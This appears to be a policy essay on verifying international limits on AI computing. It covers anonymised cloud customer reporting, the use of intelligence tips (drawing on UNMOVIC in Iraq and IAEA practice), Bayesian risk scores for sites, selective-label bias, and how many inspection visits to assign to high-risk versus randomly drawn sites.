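Customer lists are among the most sensitive records a cloud company holds. A list with chip counts would show rivals which developer had just tripled its computing power and was probably training a new model. Foreign inspectors could also use it to learn which companies work for a country's armed forces. Heim and colleagues warn that oversight through cloud companies could make it harder for US providers to sell abroad, especially to foreign governments.

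Inspectors could manage without most of the names. An operator with 10,000 H100s might report only this (the figures are invented):

| Type of customer | Share of computing | Number of customers | Largest customer's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | 60% | 4 | 45% |
| Other businesses | 25% | 1,800 | 1% |
| Government bodies | 10% | 1 | 10% |
| Universities | 5% | 12 | 2% |

The last two columns are the most informative. On its own, a 60 per cent share for AI developers could mean one customer with 6,000 chips, which could reach the limit in four days, or 60 customers with 100 chips each, every one of which would need eight months. The full table shows that one developer has 4,500 chips and that no ordinary business has more than about 100.

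Even this table can identify a customer, because anyone who knows the country may be able to guess who the single government customer is. An operator might therefore have to merge that row with another. The table also doesn't show whether two of the four developers have the same parent company, or whether the operator has filed an AI laboratory under "other businesses". A code for each corporate group, the same at every site, would let inspectors add up a customer's chips without learning its name. They could then ask for the names only of customers with more than a set number of chips, and check a few of the smaller entries on the operator's premises without taking copies. Someone would still have to assign the codes honestly, and a government that wanted to hide its own project couldn't be trusted to do so.

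## Intelligence, tips and open sources

A government that hides a computing project may also control the records that would reveal it, so inspectors would need information from somebody else, such as another state, a foreign supplier or a worker willing to talk. Such information is scarce and often wrong, but inspectors can learn the address of an undeclared site from a single tip.

### What each source can reveal

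| Source | What it can add to declared data | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| States' intelligence, such as intercepted messages, satellite images and payment records | The address of a hidden site and who pays for it | The supplier may refuse to show its evidence |
| Whistleblowers | What the chips are running, or which rooms inspectors didn't see | Fear of punishment, grudges or hope of a reward |
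| Interviews with staff | Whether separate accounts of a site agree | The government may be listening |
| Procurement and hiring traces | Orders for cooling equipment, or job adverts for technicians, in a place with no declared site | Ordinary businesses leave the same traces |
| Public research | A result that needed more computing than anyone declared | A secret project need not publish |

Satellites can already pick out most sites above about 10 MW, so tips matter most for smaller ones. In their 2025 draft agreement, Scher and colleagues rate whistleblowers as very useful for international verification of sites of every size from 16 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. These ratings are their own judgements, and the one for small sites looks too high. If each person who knows about a hidden site has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, a site known to 200 people has an 87 per cent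 chance of at least one report that year, while a room known to three has only a 3 per cent chance. A project spread over 130 such rooms would almost certainly produce a report, but that report might expose only one room.

Secret projects may also come to need fewer people. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect. That would leave fewer researchers to interview or to report a violation. Some AI research needs very little hardware. Scher cites a finding that developers could have used fewer than eight H100s to produce about half of the new methods behind two leading models, and he knows of no way to find every cluster that small.

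### The sites that governments named in Iraq

The best-documented test of governments' tips took place in Iraq just before the 2003 war. UNMOVIC, the UN inspection body led by Hans Blix, searched the country for chemical and biological weapons and banned missiles from November 2002 to March 2003. It carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, 88 of them new to inspectors, according to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*.

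Blix later told Britain's Iraq Inquiry (2010) that his team had received about 100 suggestions of sites to visit. It had time for about 30 and found no weapons of mass destruction at any of them, but it found illegally imported missile engines at one site and a stash of nuclear documents at another. In the IAEA Bulletin in 2004, Blix had also counted some empty chemical warheads as a success, but he told the inquiry that inspectors had found these themselves at a site Iraq had declared. The tips led to finds at two or three of about 30 sites, or 7 to 10 per cent.

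British officials told the inquiry that four out of ten of their own tips were hits, a much better figure. Blix replied that the hits were only "fragments". An inspectorate that records how often tips are right would have to decide beforehand what counts as a hit, because a tip about chemical weapons that leads only to documents is wrong about the main point.

Iraq had destroyed most of its banned weapons in 1991, many of them in secret, so tips about large stockpiles could hardly have been right. The Iraqi case shows that intelligence agencies can be confident and wrong, but not how often tips would lead inspectors to a real violation.

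The empty sites were still informative. If each tip had independently had even a 10 per cent chance of leading to a banned weapon, the chance of 30 failures in a row would have been only 4 per cent. Blix thought London and Washington should have concluded that their sources were poor. British defence intelligence had another explanation, which could account for any number of empty sites. In a report quoted by the Iraq Inquiry, it said the Iraqis had noticed which inspections relied on intelligence and now kept banned material in one place for no more than 24 hours.

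Gaps in Iraq's records made the tips look more credible. Blix told the Security Council in February 2003 that an Iraqi document suggested about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent were unaccounted for, but he warned against assuming the agent existed. UNMOVIC had found only a few empty munitions. Blix later acknowledged that Iraq's bookkeeping had probably been worse than he thought. Inspectors looking for chips could also give a tip too much credit because of gaps in records. A country's unaccounted-for chips are only weak support for a tip about one particular building.

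Insiders had been a better source in the 1990s. Iraq denied having a biological weapons programme until 1995, although an earlier UN team suspected it had one. Blix told the inquiry that the breakthrough came when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected to Jordan and admitted that the programme had existed. Interviews inside Iraq were harder to arrange and to trust. UNMOVIC asked for 54 private interviews with scientists in early 2003 and got 14. In *Notes for the briefing of the Security Council on the thirteenth quarterly*, Blix (2003) warned that the regime "continued to cast a shadow on the credibility of all interviews".

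### How the IAEA checks a report

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a standing procedure for information that one state gives it about another. Its *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) describes this information as a very small part of what the agency knows. By comparison, states sent the agency around 700,000 entries a year from their own nuclear accounts. It also received about 150 reports a year of nuclear-related purchase enquiries that suppliers had refused. AI chip makers could report refused orders in the same way.

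The IAEA's staff take roughly these steps before acting:

1. Specialists judge whether the source is credible, whether the technical details make sense and whether the matter falls under the state's obligations.
2. A group responsible for that state compares the report with its declarations, inspection results, satellite images and published research.
3. If a concern remains, the IAEA approaches the state. It may ask for an explanation by letter or arrange a visit.
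4. Managers and a separate committee review the group's overall evaluation of the state.

Only staff who need the information for their work can see it, and the safeguards department keeps it on its own computer network. The IAEA says that some reports have proved accurate and others not credible, but it doesn't say how many of each. It says it can resolve the concern in most cases.

The third step is harder when the supplier wants to stay anonymous. Tariq Rauf, a former IAEA official interviewed by Gevorgyan (2026) in *IAEA Safeguards Under Pressure*, said that states providing intelligence often insist on anonymity. He thought the IAEA could ask questions based on such a report but needed other evidence to go further. A statement quoted in LobeLog's *IAEA Intelligence Acquisition Practices* called on the IAEA to disclose where outside information came from and defend it in open debate.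 Disclosure would make it easier for an accused state to answer the allegations, but many suppliers would probably stop sharing.

The accused state may also refuse to answer. According to the journal *Russia in Global Affairs*, Iran told the IAEA that it did not have to respond to papers from intelligence services, which it called fabricated. The journal also argues that such information led to almost all of the IAEA board's findings that states had broken their obligations, which is a reason to write clear rules for its use.

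### Three ways to use a tip

An AI inspectorate could treat a tip as one indicator in a site's risk score. A visit to the site would then look like any other routine inspection, which would protect the source and avoid accusing the state. Inspectors could also give a doubtful report a small weight instead of having to accept or reject it.

But a tip can't raise the score of an undeclared site, which has none, and a declared site might go uninspected for years despite a good tip. Suppose a declared site has a 3 per cent chance of a visit each year, like an ordinary chemical plant. A tip that made it five times as likely to be chosen would raise that chance to only 15 per cent. States would also be unable to recalculate scores based on secret reports, whereas they can recalculate the OPCW's. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) noted that Russian diplomats had complained of "intelligence-driven" nuclear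 inspections.

A separate visit, outside the yearly draw, is the only one of the three options that can get inspectors into an undeclared building. It also lets them go while the evidence is fresh. Surprise is possible even with government escorts. In Iraq, inspectors told their escorts when to be ready but not where they were going, and UNMOVIC (2003) saw no convincing evidence that the Iraqis ever knew in advance. But everyone can tell that such a visit rests on a suspicion. If inspectors find nothing, the accuser loses credibility and may have exposed a source. This may help explain why, as Scher notes, no state has ever used its right to a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

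Asking the state for an explanation is easier and fairer. An honest operator might clear up a report of missing chips within a day by producing a delivery note. But the request also warns a dishonest operator, who could remove the equipment before inspectors arrive. Such a warning matters less in nuclear inspections, because nuclear work can leave particles that the IAEA collects on cloth swipes. An emptied server room might still hold cables and cooling pipes, but these would not reliably show what chips had run there or what they had computed.

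The best choice depends on what the tip alleges. Inspectors can safely ask about a campus with 50,000 accelerators, because nobody could empty it before they arrived. If a tip concerns a few hundred chips in a rented hall, asking could give someone time to move them, so inspectors should check the tip quietly and then either visit without warning or wait for better evidence. The score is best suited to doubts about a declared site's records.

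### What the two AI proposals would do

The 2025 draft agreement by Scher and colleagues relies on challenge inspections. States would send intelligence to an "Information Consolidation division" within the agreement's technical body, and any state could request an inspection. A request would need "credible information" and the consensus of an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. The host country would then have 24 hours to grant access. During that time, officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. No country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

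Searching vehicles would make it hard to remove chips during those 24 hours, but the operator could still delete logs and models. The consensus rule is a bigger problem because it would let the United States or China block an inspection on its own territory, whereas the chemical weapons treaty gives the inspected state no right to refuse. The accused country would also have to approve the inspectors, so it could delay an inspection even after the council agreed to it.

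The limit of 20 visits is a political judgement, as such limits usually are. When the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated a nuclear test ban in 1963, Moscow offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Daley (2026) observes in *Proving the Negative* that neither number came from a technical expert. Each number reflected how much uncertainty a government would accept and how much spying it feared.

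Another clause could discourage tips altogether. It requires the technical body to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to both the United States and China. Read literally, the clause would send an American report about a hidden Chinese site straight to the Chinese government. The draft also requires the body to protect whistleblowers' identities, but a detailed account of a secret project may reveal its author even if it doesn't name them. The clause would need an exception for reports about either country.

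Scher's June 2026 paper is a catalogue of 28 possible measures for detecting forbidden research, rather than a draft treaty. It does not cover choosing sites, but Scher considers secret data centres the hardest part of the problem. Eight of the measures deal with covert projects, and he expects whistleblowers and intelligence to be the most effective of these. For searches, he suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve warrants. An accused government would find it harder to control a judge than a council on which it has a veto, though a government could still refuse to accept any judge it disliked.

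Both proposals would offer whistleblowers asylum and anonymous channels, and the 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues would also make secrecy contracts unenforceable against them. The proposals differ on payment. The 2025 draft mentions it only as an option, because it might look like paying citizens to betray their country. The 2026 paper cites a US financial regulator's scheme that gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties the regulator collects. The scheme has paid out over $2 billion since 2010.

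Rewards can also produce false reports. Blix told the Iraq Inquiry that defectors who hope for a reward tend to say what their questioners want to hear. The American scheme limits this by paying only after it has collected a penalty. An AI inspectorate could likewise pay only after inspectors had found the chips, although it would need another source of money, because the draft's sanctions don't include fines.

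### Checking a report before acting on it

The supplier of a tip can be honest but mistaken, or can have its own reasons for wanting a site opened. A visit to a rival's data centre could reveal which chips the rival has and how it connects them. Because there are only 20 challenge inspections a year, a state could also use false tips to waste visits that might have found its own sites or an ally's.

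A second source helps only if it is independent of the first. Suppose inspectors think there is a 1 per cent chance that a building hides chips. An intelligence agency then reports that it does, and such a report is 20 times as likely if the chips are there as if they are not. The chance rises to 17 per cent. An equally good report from a second agency with its own source would raise it to 80 per cent. If both agencies had relied on the same defector, the chance would stay at 17 per cent, and a score that counted the reports as independent would wrongly put it at 80.

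Agencies rarely want to say whether they share a source, so inspectors should look for a different kind of evidence, preferably their own. Electricity records or a new satellite image could support a defector's claim that a site is running without depending on the defector. Blix believed that his team avoided the agencies' errors because it based its conclusions mainly on overhead images and interviews and rarely dealt with the agencies' sources.

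The inspectorate should also record how accurate each supplier's past tips were. It needs more than a few tips to judge a supplier, since one with two correct tips out of five may be just as reliable as one with four out of five. A state could build up a good record with easy tips about small violations and then use it to make one important lie believable. The record should therefore separate minor finds from major ones and note whether inspectors found what the tip had described.

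Suppliers of intelligence need some feedback too, or they will go on trusting bad sources. Blix wanted information to flow only one way, from intelligence agencies to inspectors, but he thought his team had probably told the agencies whether a tip led to anything. For a computing site, "found" or "not found" would be enough, and would tell the supplier nothing about the rest of the building.

A small unit could handle all of this before the site selectors see anything. It would know who had supplied each report and would grade the supplier and the content separately, since a reliable agency can pass on an implausible story. The selectors would receive only the address, the allegation and the grades, so they could not favour a friendly government's tip or leak its source. However, the unit could bury a report by grading it low. Its staff should therefore come from several countries and work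 for the inspectorate, not on loan from governments. UNMOVIC adopted that rule partly to keep out intelligence agents, according to the Arms Control Association. A second team should regrade a random sample of the rejected reports.

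## Combining indicators into a risk score

Inspectors may have a chip count, an electricity reading and a graded tip for one site, and different records for the next. To rank the sites, they need to combine each site's records into one score. They can add points, multiply factors or calculate a probability, and the choice of method can change which site ranks first.

### Three ways to build a score

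Adding points is the simplest way to combine indicators. An inspectorate might give a site 30 points for a chip gap, 20 for a mismatch in its electricity use and 10 for a tip, then rank sites by their totals. This assumes that an indicator deserves the same number of points whatever else inspectors know about the site. It also lets a site with many small oddities outrank a site with one serious gap.

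Multiplying factors, as the OPCW does in its A15 score, assumes that each factor matters in proportion to the others. Doubling one factor doubles the whole score, which adds many more points at a site that already scores high. Errors multiply too, so if three factors are each 50 per cent too high, the score is about 3.4 times its correct value. A single factor of zero makes the whole score zero, so an inspectorate should avoid zeros.

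With Bayes' rule, inspectors calculate the probability that a site is in violation. They start from the base rate and ask how much more common each indicator is at violators than at compliant sites. Statisticians call this number the likelihood ratio. The rule is easiest to apply to odds, which compare the number of violators with the number of compliant sites:

New odds = old odds × first ratio × second ratio × third ratio

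Inspectors can check the probabilities from Bayes' rule against what they find, because about one in five of the sites rated at 20 per cent should be in violation. They can't do this with a total of 60 points, which doesn't correspond to any expected rate of violations. But Bayes' rule gives the right probabilities only if the likelihood ratios are right and, when inspectors simply multiply the ratios, if the indicators are independent.

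An inspectorate that prefers a points system can still use Bayes' rule by setting each indicator's points at ten times the base-10 logarithm of its likelihood ratio. Ratios of 8, 5 and 3 become about 9, 7 and 5 points, and each additional 10 points multiplies the odds by ten.

### A worked case

Suppose that 1 site in 200 is in violation, so the odds that a site picked at random is in violation are 1 to 199. Inspectors then learn three things about one site.

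| Evidence | How many times as common at violators | Odds of violation | Chance of violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 1 to 199 | 0.5% |
| Chip gap | 8 | 8 to 199 | 4% |
| Power mismatch | 5 | 40 to 199 | 17% |
| Tip | 3 | 120 to 199 | 38% |

No single indicator comes close to making a violation likely, but the three together raise the chance to 38 per cent.

These ratios are invented, because nobody has measured one for AI sites. Koopmanschap and Barten note that it is hard to estimate from public information what intelligence agencies could achieve by combining all their detection methods. The base rate is also a guess. *Additional research for Plan A*, from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, gives the nearest published estimate. It suggests that a well-run Chinese effort starting a year before an agreement could secretly acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of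 the world's AI computing power. That is a judgement about chips, and converting it into a share of sites would require knowing how widely the chips would be spread.

With a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the same three indicators would give a chance of 11 per cent. But changing the base rate multiplies every site's odds by the same amount, so inspectors could rank sites by suspicion without knowing the base rate. They would need to know it to honestly tell a government that the chance at its site was 38 per cent.

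### Indicators that repeat each other

The figure of 38 per cent is correct only if the indicators are independent among compliant sites and also among violators. For example, a compliant site with a chip gap must be no more likely than other compliant sites to have a power mismatch or attract a tip.

A tip can easily fail this test, for example if the informant works for a chip supplier and has only noticed the gap in the sales records. Inspectors should leave such a tip out, as they would a second report from the same defector. Without the tip, the chance of a violation is 17 per cent.

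The chip gap and the power mismatch may also have a common cause. An honest operator that installs new servers and forgets to update its declaration could show both. Suppose that 40 per cent of compliant sites with a chip gap also have a power mismatch, compared with 80 per cent of violators with a gap. Once inspectors know about the gap, the mismatch only doubles the odds of a violation. Even with an independent tip, the chance of a violation is 19 per cent, half the figure in the table.

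One practical remedy is to group the indicators that could have the same source, count only the strongest in each group and multiply across groups. *KYA* (2026) uses a similar rule in its system for rating the risk of autonomous AI agents. An agent that handles internal, confidential and medical data gets points only for the most sensitive type, but its points for separate dangerous abilities, such as running code, add up. Counting only the strongest indicator wastes some evidence when two sources overlap only in part, but it would still be sensible for a new inspectorate, which would have no data on how much they overlap.

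Inspectors also need to count evidence that a site is compliant. If 40 per cent of violators and 5 per cent of compliant sites have a gap in their chip accounts, then 60 per cent of violators and 95 per cent of compliant sites don't. Finding no gap should therefore multiply the odds that a site is in violation by 60/95, or about 0.63. If inspectors counted only bad signs, the sites with the most records would tend to look worst, because more records offer more chances to find something odd.

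### Why suspicion should be multiplied by capacity

If the aim is to prevent harm, a ranking of sites should reflect expected harm, which is the probability of a violation multiplied by the harm it could do. The table below uses the number of H100-equivalents as a proxy for that harm.

| Site | H100-equivalents | Chance of violation | Chance × size | Chance × square root of size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
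| Campus with nothing suspicious | 100,000 | 0.5% | 500 | 1.6 |
| Data centre with a chip gap and a power mismatch | 5,000 | 17% | 850 | 12 |
| Rented hall with all three indicators | 200 | 38% | 76 | 5.4 |

Ranking by suspicion alone would put the rented hall first, and ranking by size alone would put the campus first. Multiplying the two puts the data centre first. Adding points for suspicion to points for size would not reflect that the same increase in suspicion matters more at a larger site. If the chance of a violation rises from 1 to 10 per cent, the expected harm rises by 9,000 H100-equivalents at the campus and by only 18 at the hall, but an additive score would rise by the same amount at both.

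The last column matters because harm may not grow in proportion to the number of chips. Even the rented hall could reach 10^24 FLOP, the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft, in about four months. If states think any breach is nearly as serious as a large one, size should count for less, and taking its square root moves the hall ahead of the campus. No calculation can settle which version is right, so states would have to agree on one before seeing the first ranking.

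Once the score includes capacity, the base rate can change the ranking. If 1 site in 20 were in violation, the chance at the campus would rise tenfold, to 5 per cent. The chance at the data centre would rise only fourfold, to 68 per cent, so the campus would rank first in the fourth column. The inspectorate should therefore test its ranking with several base rates and treat sites that change places as roughly equal.

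### Missing and late data

Some records will be missing. Statisticians often replace missing values with the average, as Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) did in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, a study of US workplace inspections. That is reasonable in research on past records, but operators could exploit it. If a balanced account multiplies a site's odds by 0.63, an account with a gap multiplies them by 8, and a missing account leaves them unchanged, an operator with a gap can avoid the eightfold increase by not filing.

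The inspectorate can remove the advantage of not reporting by scoring a missing declaration as if it had revealed missing chips. A ratio of 8 for a missing declaration would be a rule to encourage reporting rather than an estimate, since many operators who miss a deadline are just disorganised. The inspectorate should record "not reported" in the file so that nobody mistakes the penalty for evidence of missing chips.

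The penalty for late data could grow with the delay. For example, the ratio for a balanced account might rise from 0.63 to 8 over the six months after the next account was due, passing 2.2 at the halfway point. Filing a few days late would barely change the ratio.

Inspectors should leave a site's score unchanged when a record is missing for reasons outside the operator's control, for instance because clouds hid the site from a satellite. Missing utility records are harder to score, because the state may be withholding them rather than the operator. If a government blocks the records for a whole region, the inspectorate could raise the score of every site there. This would send more visits to the region, though it would not help the inspectorate choose among those sites.

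Suspiciously good reports need checking as well. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) used to choose workplaces to inspect by the injury rates employers reported. In *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies*, the Center for Progressive Reform points out that selection by injury rate alone misses firms whose rates are low because their reports are inaccurate. OSHA had a partial remedy. According to Johnson and colleagues, each year it added some workplaces to its target list because they had not answered its survey or had reported very few injuries.

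### Why past inspections mislead

After a few years, an inspectorate could try to learn the ratios from its own results, using a machine-learning model to compare sites where inspectors found violations with sites where they found none. But inspectors can find violations only at the sites they visit. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) call this problem "selective labels" in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*.

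Suppose that large and small sites are equally likely to be in violation, at 1 in 200, but inspectors make 190 visits a year to large sites and 10 to small ones. After ten years and 100 visits to small sites, there is a 61 per cent chance that they have found no violations there. A model trained on these results could rate small sites as safe. Inspectors who followed it would visit small sites even less often, making the mistake harder to discover.

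De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that standard statistical corrections often fail here, even if the records contain every relevant fact. A typical correction gives extra weight to the few inspected sites that resemble the uninspected ones, so it cannot work if inspectors never visited any such sites. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) reaches exact answers if every kind of case has some chance of selection and if, among cases with the same recorded facts, selection does not depend on the outcome.

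An AI inspectorate could easily break both conditions. It would break the first if it never visited low-scoring sites, and the second if it acted on secret tips that never entered the training data, because the model couldn't account for the inspectors' reasons for choosing those sites. Random visits satisfy both conditions because any site can be drawn and nobody's private information affects the draw.

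Inspectors also differ in strictness. *Beyond Ads* (2021), a review of learning algorithms in public policy, cites evidence that two health inspectors can give the same restaurant very different scores, and that inspections of mines, nursing homes and nuclear plants vary similarly. A model trained on such results may lead to more visits wherever the strictest inspectors work. Assigning teams to sites at random would let an inspectorate measure how much the teams differ in strictness and correct for it.

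### Learning from random tax audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has dealt with selective labels for decades by running two kinds of audit. Most audits target tax returns that look wrong. The IRS also audits about 15,000 returns a year that it draws at random within groups of taxpayers, and it trains its main risk score only on these random audits.

Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, tested whether one set of audits could both catch under-reporting and measure how much there was. They treated the random audits from 2006 to 2014 as the whole population, so they knew the true result for every tax return. Each year, an algorithm chose 600 of more than 10,000 returns, using 500 facts from each. It received the results a year later, and its choices in the first two years were entirely random. The researchers ran each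 method 20 times on different subsets of the data.

| How the algorithm chose returns | Under-reported tax found | Average error in estimated under-reporting | Spread of that error between runs | Audits that found less than $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53% |
| Highest predicted amounts | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 37% |
| Highest predicted amounts, with a tenth at random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38% |
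| Weighted random draw | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 38% |

All three targeted methods found more than three times as much money as random selection, and the differences among them were within the margin of error. Always choosing the cases with the highest predictions produced badly biased estimates for the population. Choosing a tenth of the cases at random cut that bias by more than half, with little or no loss of revenue.

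The weighted draw removed nearly all the bias. The algorithm sorts returns into groups by predicted risk, draws a group with odds that favour the riskier ones, then draws a return at random within it. Because the researchers know each return's chance of selection, they can divide each result by that chance. The same correction would work for computing sites:

Estimated number of violators = sum of (1 ÷ chance of a visit) over all violations found

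Suppose inspectors find two violators at sites that each had a 10 per cent chance of a visit and one at a site that had a 1 per cent chance. The estimate is 10 + 10 + 100, or 120 violators. The method is right on average, but here one find at a site that was unlikely to be visited accounts for most of the total. This is why the estimates in the last row of the table varied so much from run to run. Henderson and colleagues reduced the spread by guaranteeing every group a minimum chance of selection. One version reduced the spread to 24.5 per cent and still found $40.5 million.

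The good result for the highest predictions may not carry over to site inspections, because that method also started with two years of random audits and chose from a population that was itself a random sample. An inspectorate that began by visiting only suspicious sites would have neither advantage. Henderson and colleagues also left out the effect of audit rules on how much tax people evade.

### Evidence that prediction helps

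The study by Johnson and colleagues is unusually strong because OSHA had randomised many of its inspections. Each year OSHA listed the roughly 3,500 workplaces with the highest reported injury rates and another 7,000 with the next highest. When a local office couldn't visit every workplace on a list, software randomly picked which ones it would visit. The study compared 6,977 cases from 2001 to 2010 in which the software picked a workplace and 9,164 in which it didn't. On average, an inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a 9 per cent reduction.

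Johnson and colleagues then trained one model to predict how many injuries each workplace would have and another to predict how many an inspection would prevent. The models used facts such as industry, size, location and past injuries. They trained the models on half of the cases and tested them on the other half, using 250 different splits. They estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries with the same number of inspections by choosing the workplaces where inspections would prevent the most. Choosing the workplaces with the most predicted injuries worked nearly as well. In The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024), they put the gain at up to 16,000 fewer injured workers and nearly $1 billion over the decade. The gains were similar when they trained the models on lists from 2001 to 2006 and tested them on later ones, so OSHA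 could have made these predictions at the time.

The simulation only moved visits among workplaces already on OSHA's lists, so it can't show what inspectors would have found elsewhere. It also assumed that employers would not react to a new selection rule. Johnson and colleagues checked this assumption by comparing workplaces just above and just below the cut-off for a list. Those just above it were about 30 percentage points more likely to get a visit, and the ones that inspectors didn't visit had no fewer injuries than workplaces just below it. But OSHA usually changed the cut-offs from year to year and told workplaces they were on a list only when an inspector arrived, so this result is weak evidence of how operators would respond to a published score.

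Employers also report injuries whether or not an inspector visits, so Johnson and colleagues could check their predictions at uninspected workplaces. Predictions about uninspected computing sites could not be checked this way, because operators would not report a forbidden training run.

Water pollution is closer to the AI case in that regulators often learn of a violation only by visiting. Each year, they inspect less than 10 per cent of the more than 300,000 facilities that the US Clean Water Act covers. Miyuki Hino, Elinor Benami and Nina Brooks trained models on past inspections to predict each facility's chance of failing one, based on its location, industry and inspection history. The researchers then simulated four ways of reassigning visits.

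*Stanford students deploy machine learning to aid environmental monitoring* (Stanford News, 2018) reports that simulated inspections with the fewest constraints caught up to seven times as many violations as current practice. They caught twice as many when the researchers added realistic limits, such as a minimum chance of inspection for every facility and separate budgets for each state, so the minimum chance of inspection probably doesn't explain the whole drop. The simulation left out changes in technology and policy, and the possibility that facilities would manipulate their data or become less careful once they knew their risk of a visit was low. The researchers suggested random visits and regular retraining of the model as partial remedies.

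The sevenfold gain was also a prediction about uninspected facilities, based on a model trained on inspected ones. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) field-tested a similar model, which predicted severe violations of hazardous-waste rules from past inspections of about 2 per cent of sites. *Can Machine Learning Improve the Environment* reports that the researchers expected the model to raise the share of inspections that found a severe violation by 46 per cent. In the national field test, the share rose by 79 per cent. Early results from the University of Chicago (2019) had shown severe violations at 40 per cent of the sites selected using the model, compared with 22 per cent of those the EPA chose.

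Selective data made the estimate too low in this case, but they could just as easily make another model look better than it is. EPA staff doubted the model until the field test, according to the university's E&E Lab, and the agency then adopted it nationwide. Envirotec's *Environment Agency to deploy AI to target waste crime and non-compliance* (2026) reports that England's Environment Agency is making a similar change, replacing routine, time-based inspections with risk-based ones that use machine learning.

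### Starting without data

These regulators had years of inspections to learn from, and violations were common. Between 2020 and 2024, inspectors found violations at 85 per cent of the large hazardous-waste sites they visited, or 4,661 of 5,499 (Borst 2026, *Watchdog*). In the tax study, 47 per cent of random audits found at least $200 of under-reported tax, so if a tenth of the 600 yearly audits were chosen at random, those 60 audits would uncover about 28 such cases a year.

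An AI inspectorate would start with no past inspections. At a base rate of 1 in 200, making 200 random visits a year would find about ten violators in ten years. If four of those ten had a chip gap, the true share of violators with a gap could be anywhere from 12 to 74 per cent. If 5 per cent of compliant sites also had a gap, the ratio of the two shares, which was 8 in the worked case, could be anywhere from about 2 to 15.

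The inspectorate would therefore have to begin with expert judgement. It should use a few indicators with a clear physical or accounting basis and give them rough weights, because nobody knows enough to justify precise ones. Inspectors should record their estimate for each site before a visit and compare it with what they find, including any errors in the site's declaration.

States could also run trials before an agreement takes effect. Volunteer operators would leave some chips off a mock declaration, and inspectors who didn't know which ones had would record how often the gap and the power mismatch appeared. Fifty such sites would provide as many known cases as fifty years of random visits that found one violation a year. A trial could not show how often real insiders send tips, and volunteers might hide chips less carefully than a government that feared getting caught.

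## Dividing visits between high-risk and randomly drawn sites

An inspectorate that ranks sites by risk score must still decide how many visits to make to the highest-ranked sites and how many to sites drawn at random. The best split depends on how many violators the score misses and how much operators fear getting caught.

### What AI proposals suggest

Published proposals tend to put the largest sites first. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) argues that inspectors should visit only the largest clusters of chips, because on-site inspections cause political trouble. Soviet objections to such inspections held up arms control agreements during the Cold War. In the 1990s, US drug companies lobbied against a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets.

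Visiting only giant campuses makes sense if an agreement covers only the largest training runs. If the limit were as low as 10^24 FLOP, inspectors who visited only giant campuses would never see many of the sites where a training run could exceed it.

Some proposals add visits prompted by suspicion. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, a 2025 proposal, combines audits of major data centres with challenge inspections of facilities that states suspect of exceeding a computing limit. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) write that a surge of chip imports into a region, far beyond what its declared sites need, could justify such a visit. They also suggest periodic inspections, citing as a precedent the New START treaty between the United States and Russia, which allowed 18 tightly structured inspections a year.

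In these proposals, random sampling is mainly a way to choose chips. Belfield suggests that inspectors could check a few randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering, which would reveal little about an operator's business. Belfield also thinks random audits of a chip registry would probably catch diversion, because anyone planning a frontier training run needs so many chips.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) presents calculations for a scheme of this kind. Software on each chip would save a fingerprint of the model in its memory at random moments, on average once every ten days. Inspectors would examine a random sample of an operator's chips and ask for the training records that explain each fingerprint. A single chip used in a forbidden run could expose the whole run.

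Big runs are easier to catch this way because they use more chips. Suppose an operator has 100,000 H100s, and inspectors want a 90 per cent chance of catching a run that reaches twice the limit no more than a month after it ends. They would have to examine about 770 chips a year if the limit were about 10^25 FLOP, but only 60 if it were 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP.

Shavit estimates that enforcing a limit of 10^25 FLOP worldwide would require 232,000 chip inspections a year, from a stock of 10 million fast chips. That would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. But the scheme needs chips that can record their own activity securely, and many chips already sold can't do this.

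Proposals like these leave open how an inspectorate with a fixed number of visits should divide them among buildings.

### How many random visits it takes

Random visits can uncover undeclared sites if inspectors have a list of places to draw from. In the study of the US electricity grid described earlier, Parshall uses large electricity customers as the list. An operator would hide chips in a building that uses at least five times as much power as the chips do, because the grid screen might detect them in a building that uses less. About 235,000 American sites use enough power to hide 16 H100s in this way.

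Suppose that S of N possible hosts have hidden chips, and that inspectors visit k hosts at random without returning to any. Each hidden site then has a k/N chance of a visit. If d is the chance that a visit to the right building finds the chips, a hidden site escapes with probability 1 − d × k/N, and:

Chance that all of them escape ≈ (1 − d × k/N)^S

The formula is approximate because it treats the sites' chances as independent, which they are not if inspectors never return to a site. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026) compares inspecting satellites this way to drawing balls from an urn without replacement. The error is tiny when inspectors visit only a small share of the sites.

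If inspectors want a chance g of finding at least one hidden site, they can set the chance of escape to 1 − g and solve for the number of visits:

k = N × [1 − (1 − g)^(1/S)] ÷ d

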